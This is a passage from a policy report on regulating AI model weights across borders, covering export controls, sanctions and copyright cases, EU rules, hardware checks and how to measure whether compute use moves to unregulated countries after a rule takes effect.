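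A developer thus needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them for everyone in the world. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a company that sells access to a model would be unlikely to give the model away just to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption mattered more for developers that wanted to publish anyway, and their models would spread furthest.

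BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in withholding a model from somebody who can download a better one. The control therefore covered less whenever anyone published a stronger open model, and a Chinese developer could have freed American closed models from the control by publishing one. The rule still covered the strongest closed models, which a rival state would most want, so the LessWrong essay is too dismissive when it calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of such exemptions.

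The idea never got a real test, because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the rule the month companies had to start complying. BIS then deleted category 4E091, which covered model weights, in November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, so American law still applies to a chip in Seoul but no longer to the weights made with it.

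### What American controls on weights remain

Closed weights probably still fall under the general US export rules for software and technology. An American company would need a licence to send them to a firm on the Entity List, to an embargoed country such as Cuba, or to anyone it knew would use them for weapons of mass destruction. The US government can also attach conditions about weights to chip licences, as it does for H200-class chips sold to China. But an American developer could now often send its weights to an ordinary Malaysian or Chinese company without a licence.

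Whether software counts as exported also depends on how foreigners access it. Offering it for download abroad is an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting foreigners use it on an American server historically has not been, as long as they couldn't download it or receive any code. Under this traditional view, a developer that sells its model's answers to customers in Beijing is not exporting anything.

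In an emergency, the president could try to block a transfer under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Redwood Research interprets as covering weights. But the act exempts "information or informational materials", and a developer could argue that weights, as a file of numbers, qualify.

The export regulations do not cover published weights. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

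Companies and think tanks have since made the case for openness more fully. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a financial interest in open models, because many customers run them on computers it rents out. Its argument is still sound for computer security, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find and repair a flaw. The argument is weaker for biology, because even if a model sped up the design of both a pathogen and a vaccine, the vaccine would still have to go through trials and manufacturing.

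Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in developing them. China is the obvious candidate. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers turned to open weights after the American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. An American ban would leave their models available to everyone, including Americans. This is a good reason not to ban models that are no better than the Chinese ones, but it does little to justify publishing a much more capable model.

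### Sanctioning software that nobody controls

A government that cannot recall a file might still forbid people to use it. The United States tried this in August 2022 with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. People pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't easily connect the deposit to the withdrawal. The service runs on smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically. The US Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, and it forbade Americans to use it.

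The developers had given up control of the main contracts in 2020 and could not have switched them off. Six users sued the Treasury over its sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The emergency powers act lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own something that nobody could change, remove or keep others from using. It left any update to the act to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a judge in Texas permanently barred it from enforcing them.

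Prosecutors had more success against individual developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

A closed model is a much easier target for sanctions than Tornado Cash was. The developer owns the weights, keeps them secret and can delete them, so a court would probably treat them as property. Published weights are more like Tornado Cash's smart contracts because no one can stop other people from using them, though the developer may keep some rights under a licence. The *Van Loon* ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and a court elsewhere might read "property" more broadly.

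Winning that argument would not have made the sanctions fully effective. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply but never stopped. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed the project's source code, but a professor at Johns Hopkins University soon posted it again. Regulators have one advantage with AI. Ethereum's computers run the smart contracts automatically, but a model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, and a government can sanction the owner of those chips in the ordinary way.

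### Bringing in a model trained elsewhere

Courts have already heard a copyright case against a developer that trained a model in one country and offered it in another. The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty had to drop its training claim because it had no evidence that any training had taken place in Britain.

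In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty still had a claim about importing. Under English law, a company can be liable for knowingly importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this test (Adde, 2026). The High Court rejected the claim in November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an AI model can in principle be an "article", the law firm CMS reports. But she found that this one was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

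Safety regulators may find the point about articles more useful than the result. States have long kept dangerous toys and medicines off their markets, wherever they were made. If weights can count as an imported article, a legislature could ban companies from importing untested models. Customs officers would not see the download, so the duty would have to fall on whoever distributes the model in the country.

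The judge allowed Getty to appeal, and Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In a short High Court ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge called the question novel and important and said that reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. She also noted that all versions of the models in the case had been retired. However, Stability had published the weights of Stable Diffusion, so people who had downloaded them could keep using them.

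A court in Munich has since disagreed with her about what a model contains. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly, and held that the model contained copies because users could get the original songs out of it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges also ruled on the training, which took place in the United States. They found that German law on collecting societies gave them jurisdiction, then spent 30 pages on American fair use doctrine.

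A safety regulator could rarely do the same. The Munich judges could rule against training in America because America has a copyright law for them to apply. If a developer trains a model in a country with no rule on safety testing, a foreign judge applying that country's law has nothing to enforce.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Under Recital 106, any provider placing such a model on the EU market should comply, wherever the training took place. The Commission can therefore act against the provider without deciding whether the weights contain copies or which country's law governed the training.

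Recital 106, like other recitals, does not create duties, and Article 53, which contains the duty, does not mention training abroad. A provider could therefore argue that EU copyright law does not apply to training in a Texas data centre. Legislators who want a similar rule for safety tests should state its geographic reach in the article itself. Even then, the rule would cover those who supply the model in Europe, but not someone who downloads it and uses it privately.

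### What a regulator can still reach

Someone who runs a copied model for a large public needs many chips. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. Suppose a company copies a model with one trillion parameters and sends each customer 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. At 40% utilisation, with calculations at 16-bit precision, the company would need roughly this many H100s:

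| Customers | If the model uses every parameter | If it uses a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 million | 580 | 58 |
| 100 million | 58,000 | 5,800 |

Running the model takes at least 13 H100s, because its weights fill one terabyte even at one byte per parameter and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Real services need more, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train models and customers tend to arrive at the same hours. Still, a service with a million customers might need fewer than the 760 H100s at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply, and a regulator would probably learn of the service through its advertising before detecting its chips.

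The state can also require sites such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model and forbid cloud providers to run it. This would stop many casual users, but not those who already have the file or can get it through file-sharing. Hosts would also find it difficult to recognise the model, since a modified version could carry a new name. Gomes reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models of all kinds by 2025, and that users increasingly upload modified versions.

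Commercial users are easier to hold responsible. A hospital that builds a copied model into its booking system has an address, an insurer and patients who can sue. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model would usually not be liable under it. A company that sold a product containing the model could be.

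A person who modifies a model can escape the EU AI Act's duties for model providers more easily. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider only after a significant change, and suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is more than 3 × 10^24. Gomes objects that removing safeguards takes almost no compute, so the most dangerous changes fall far below the threshold. The abandoned American rule handled this better because it still covered fine-tuned copies.

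The original developer's duties before release matter more than any of these later controls, because after release no single company has every copy. A regulator could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. It could also require the developer to offer the model only from its own servers for a six-month trial period, so that the developer could still withdraw it if serious problems appeared.

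In 2024 the NTIA, an American telecommunications agency, recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, evaluate it, and restrict access if the risks warranted it. That is reasonable for models whose harms are slow or small. For a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence would have to come from tests before publication, because a later restriction would not recall copies already released. Pre-release duties also would not bind a foreign developer outside the regulator's reach, whose weights can still cross the border.

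### Openness with checks at the hardware

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks regulators should worry less about who has the weights. He argues that restricting open models may, paradoxically, make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to build AI systems without depending on a foreign provider. If rich countries cut off access to them, he expects users to turn to informal copies and to providers under lighter rules, leaving regulators able to see less than they do now.

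One proposal would let the weights circulate and put the checks in the chips instead. New AI chips would keep a signed record of every large training run and report regularly to a licensing authority. A chip that stopped reporting would lose some of its capabilities. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on these chips.

His evidence for the paradox is weaker than his argument. He points to chip smuggling, which shows that buyers evade controls on hardware, and to a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden chatbots. Neither measures what people do when a government restricts model weights. He also notes that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models when the provider offers it as a service, but the provider can inspect the training examples, refuse the customer and shut down the resulting model.

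The plan for registered copies also fits badly with openness. Anyone who can download unencrypted weights can load them onto a chip without the checks. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, and the model would no longer be open in the sense that Gomes defends.

The hardest cases for Gomes's proposal are models that need little compute. He acknowledges that old chips will run for years without any checks and that people already use compressed models on home computers. In February 2026 the Chinese Qwen team released models small enough to run this way. They don't need a data centre, so a regulator has no operator to question and no large electricity bill to notice. Gomes replies that a safeguard, like a door lock, need only make evasion harder. Hardware checks would do that for a model that needs thousands of chips, but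 to cover one that runs on a laptop, a regulator would have to put checks in ordinary consumer electronics, which would be far more intrusive and would probably fail anyway. Hardware checks therefore suit the largest models, and they will protect against a given capability only until developers can fit it into a small model.

It is also unclear who should be responsible for a copy that no identifiable person runs, perhaps because whoever started it has disappeared and its bills are paid automatically. The machine's owner is the most practical choice, since the owner can switch the copy off once told what is running. The original developer is easier to find and usually richer, but making developers liable forever for every copy would amount to a ban on publishing weights, even for those that had tested their models carefully. Governments could at least compensate victims through a fund that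 developers pay into, just as oil importers pay into a fund that covers spills when the shipowner cannot. If the machine is in a country that will not order the owner to act, other states can only try to block the copy's connections and payments.

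## Measuring whether activity is relocating

A rule can appear to work because the activity it covers has moved to another country. Suppose Malaysia starts requiring safety tests before large training runs, and the number of such runs there falls by half. Developers may have dropped their plans or moved them to Thailand, and the Malaysian figures would be the same either way.

### The leakage rate

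Climate economists have this problem when one country charges companies for carbon emissions and its neighbour doesn't. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same formula works for compute:

leakage = rise in unregulated use ÷ fall in regulated use

If regulated compute use falls by 100 units and unregulated use rises by 60, leakage is 60% and the net fall is 40 units. At 100% leakage, the rule has moved the activity without reducing it.

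This calculation attributes the whole rise to the rule, although compute use is growing almost everywhere. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is 34% in 90 days. Suppose the regulated countries began with 500 units and the unregulated ones with 150, and both would have grown at that rate without the rule:

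| | Before | Expected after 90 days | Actual after 90 days | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated countries | 500 | 671 | 400 | −271 |
| Unregulated countries | 150 | 201 | 210 | +9 |

Leakage is now 9 ÷ 271, or about 3%, because most of the 60-unit rise would have happened anyway and the rule cut regulated use by much more than 100 units.

The correction can also reveal leakage that the simple formula misses. If regulated use had risen to 600 and unregulated use to 230, the simple formula would not apply, because it divides by the fall in regulated use. But regulated use would be 71 units lower than expected and unregulated use 29 units higher, so leakage would be about 41% (29/71).

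Researchers have to estimate the expected figures from a comparison group that isn't subject to the rule and doesn't receive the displaced work. If a rule pushes 50 units from Malaysia to Vietnam, Malaysia ends up 50 below its expected level and Vietnam 50 above. A researcher who used Vietnam for comparison would conclude that the rule had cut Malaysian use by 100, although total use had not changed.

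Units of compute also vary more in the harm they can do than tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage wherever they are emitted. Leakage of 3% might be hundreds of weather forecasts or the one training run that most worried the regulator. A safety regulator should therefore calculate a separate leakage rate for the largest runs.

### What carbon markets have shown

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which companies need tradable permits to emit carbon. Some studies simulated a scheme's effects before it began, and others examined what companies did afterward.

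Leakage in 25 of the simulation studies averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions also fell outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spread. In Japan, companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover. An AI developer might likewise test all its models once one state required it to test some.

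The estimated leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. Leakage also depended on which countries joined. In one simulation, leakage through trade competition fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

The studies of actual behaviour found little leakage through trade in goods. The combined estimate from three of them was 3%, with an error range of −3% to 9%, so the true effect could be zero. But most such research covered years when the EU gave vulnerable industries free permits, so those industries had little reason to leave.

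The shift in investment was clearer. French, German and Chinese companies under these schemes set up more subsidiaries or invested more outside them, especially in industries that can relocate easily. This happened in China even though permits in its pilot schemes cost only about $5 a tonne on average. Simulations often miss such leakage because modellers assume that capital stays where it is.

The 27% average comes from studies that mostly concern power stations and heavy industry, so it isn't a forecast for AI. The findings on investment are more useful. They suggest that regulators should watch where developers put new data centres as well as whether they close old ones, and that even a rule that costs little to comply with may change where developers put them.

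Displacement can also happen within a country. Chen and colleagues describe two studies in which size thresholds shifted production towards smaller, more polluting firms in the same industry. A compute threshold could similarly shift work to clusters just below the limit.

### Stopping, moving and becoming visible

Suppose a developer uses a large amount of compute in Johor without any regulator knowing, and Malaysia then requires large users to report their use. The developer may stop the work, move it to a country with no such rule, or stay and file the report.

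If the activity stays, a count of chips in Johor will show no change, and an analyst might conclude that the rule had failed. The new register might mislead the other way, because 100 units would appear in it for the first time and look like a sudden move to Malaysia. Regulators therefore need an estimate of earlier use, perhaps from bills or electricity records, before they interpret a register's first year. Financial data require the same care. The 2009 treaties mostly moved deposits from one haven to another, whereas automatic exchange of account information left much of the wealth offshore but let tax authorities see more of it.

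For an oversight regime, it may be enough that training runs become visible. If a regulator knows who is training a model, and some state can make that developer test it and report accidents, it matters much less whether the chips are in Johor or Texas. Under a ban, a forbidden run is still a violation if it continues after officials learn of it, and the register has only helped them find it. The American chip rule of November 2026 falls between oversight and a ban, because Chinese companies may keep renting large clusters if the operator gets a licence.

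Counting compute by user as well as by place helps distinguish a developer that has moved from one that has stopped. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* describes a study that did this for carbon, comparing emissions within a country's borders with the worldwide emissions that served the country's consumers. The researchers found that carbon taxes do cause leakage, particularly in countries more open to trade. Suppose British developers' use of compute in Britain falls from 100 units to 40 while their use worldwide stays at 120. The unchanged total shows that they moved 60 units abroad.

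### Signs of relocation

Regulators rarely have complete records of who uses which chips, so they have to rely on indirect signs, each of which can have another explanation:

| Indicator | What relocation might look like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments by destination | More chips go to unregulated countries | The chips may be passing through, or serving ordinary growth |
| Data centre capacity and power | Unregulated countries add capacity faster | Power use does not identify the customer |
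| Cloud prices | Renting chips gets dearer in unregulated countries and cheaper in regulated ones | New chips and shortages also change prices, and large contracts are private |
| Company registrations | Developers register in unregulated countries | Staff and machines may not have moved, or tax may be the reason |
| Models released from each country | Releases shift to unregulated countries | Releases come long after decisions about where to train |
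| Models withheld from a regulated market | Developers launch elsewhere and skip that market | Privacy or competition law may be the reason, and secret models do not appear |
| Licence applications and penalties | Applications fall while demand for compute does not | Fewer penalties may mean better compliance or weaker enforcement |

Counting a country's companies and counting the activity on its territory can give opposite impressions of its role in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine recorded positions, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while production and operations in Vietnam account for four. Liu and Turobov note that neither company links nor local activity alone shows that the government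 has control.

### What the datasets count

The most useful public source on relocation is probably the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Epoch AI released in October 2026. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production and attributes 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a much smaller share of compute, because it relies more on slower chips. A study of relocation should therefore measure computing power instead of counting chips.

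Customs records can miss many imported chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, calculates that the United States must have net imports of about 15% of the world's chip production, yet the country reports only about 3% of world chip imports. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished products, so researchers have to track servers as well as loose chips.

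Countries also record the same shipment differently. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists the destination, while China records an import from Taiwan because it lists the place of manufacture. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China.

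They call smuggling "undeniable", but the gap alone shows only that servers pass through other countries, and it includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Their better evidence is that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade records average $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is far too much for ordinary machines, so many were probably AI servers, though a price does not show whether a shipment had a licence. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also sells data of this kind.

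Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. One starts from allegations about chips leaving the legal supply chain and adjusts for false reports and undiscovered cases. The other starts from the number of sellers inside China and how much they trade. Smugglers must both divert and resell each chip, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially. Regulators could check relocation similarly, by comparing how much computing capacity developers say they rent abroad with how much foreign operators say they supply.

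Other datasets cover different parts of the picture:

- Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database estimates how many chips the main designers sell. Companies rarely disclose exact figures, as Epoch AI notes, and buyers may take months to install what they receive.
- Its AI Chip Owners database records who owns chips, but Epoch AI warns that most leading developers do not own the ones they use.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) comes with a dataset of large clusters and their locations, but customers can use many of them from other countries.
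- Richardson and colleagues' registry of data centre projects outside the United States identifies operators where it can, but it is old enough to serve only as a starting point.
- The Federal Reserve (2026) published a monthly series of AI-related imports from January 2022. It treats its separate figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.
- Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the country of its authors' main organisation. A model that ByteDance trained in Malaysia would count as Chinese, so the series could reveal a developer moving its headquarters but not its training.

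### Before and after the February 2027 deadline

Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence under the American chip rule. Companies began to react within days of the rule's publication, so comparing January with March would miss the early changes. By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Banks also suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

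The "before" period should therefore end by mid-November. Ending it in July would be safer, because that month American officials began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips, and some customers may have hurried or delayed their orders as a result. December's customs figures will be hard to interpret because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day exemption.

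After the deadline, researchers might find some of the following:

| Finding | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Server shipments to Malaysia stay low | Suppliers are complying or waiting for licences | Whether Chinese companies still rent the chips already there |
| Malaysian data centres use as much power as before | The chips are still running | Who is using them |
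| Shipments to other countries rise faster than before | Operators or customers may be moving | Whether Chinese companies are the customers |
| The bureau grants many licences | Renting continues under supervision | How much continues without a licence |
| Many contracts are just below 12 million TPP | Customers are splitting their work | Whether the pieces belong to one training run |

Shipment data will not isolate the effect of the remote-access control, because the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries began on the same day. Even a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for new chips. Researchers could learn something by comparing such operators with American-owned data centres in Malaysia, which are subject to the remote-access control but exempt from the licence requirement.

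The size of the original trade is uncertain too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that the bureau did not quantify the computing involved. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese companies' remote use has a range wide enough to include a 40% fall from the central figure, so outside analysts might be unable to detect even a large effect.

Chinese companies could also move their work to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not appear to cover. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents there would hardly show up in national totals, because it would be less than 2% of the compute that King attributes to American cloud providers. Other companies might replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security could still claim success, because its stated aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres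 to get round its chip restrictions. But a regulator worried about accidents would see little improvement if a developer trained the same model on different chips.

The bureau could answer most of these questions with records that operators already keep for billing. It could ask each operator for monthly compute use by customer and ultimate parent, from July 2026 to mid-2027. The bureau could then see which Chinese customers left, which stayed under a licence and which reappeared in smaller contracts elsewhere. Non-Chinese customers in the same buildings would be an imperfect comparison group, since some of them will rent the chips that Chinese customers give up. Operators that fear penalties for past rentals may be reluctant to share their records, so the bureau would probably get better data if it promised not to use the records for prosecutions.
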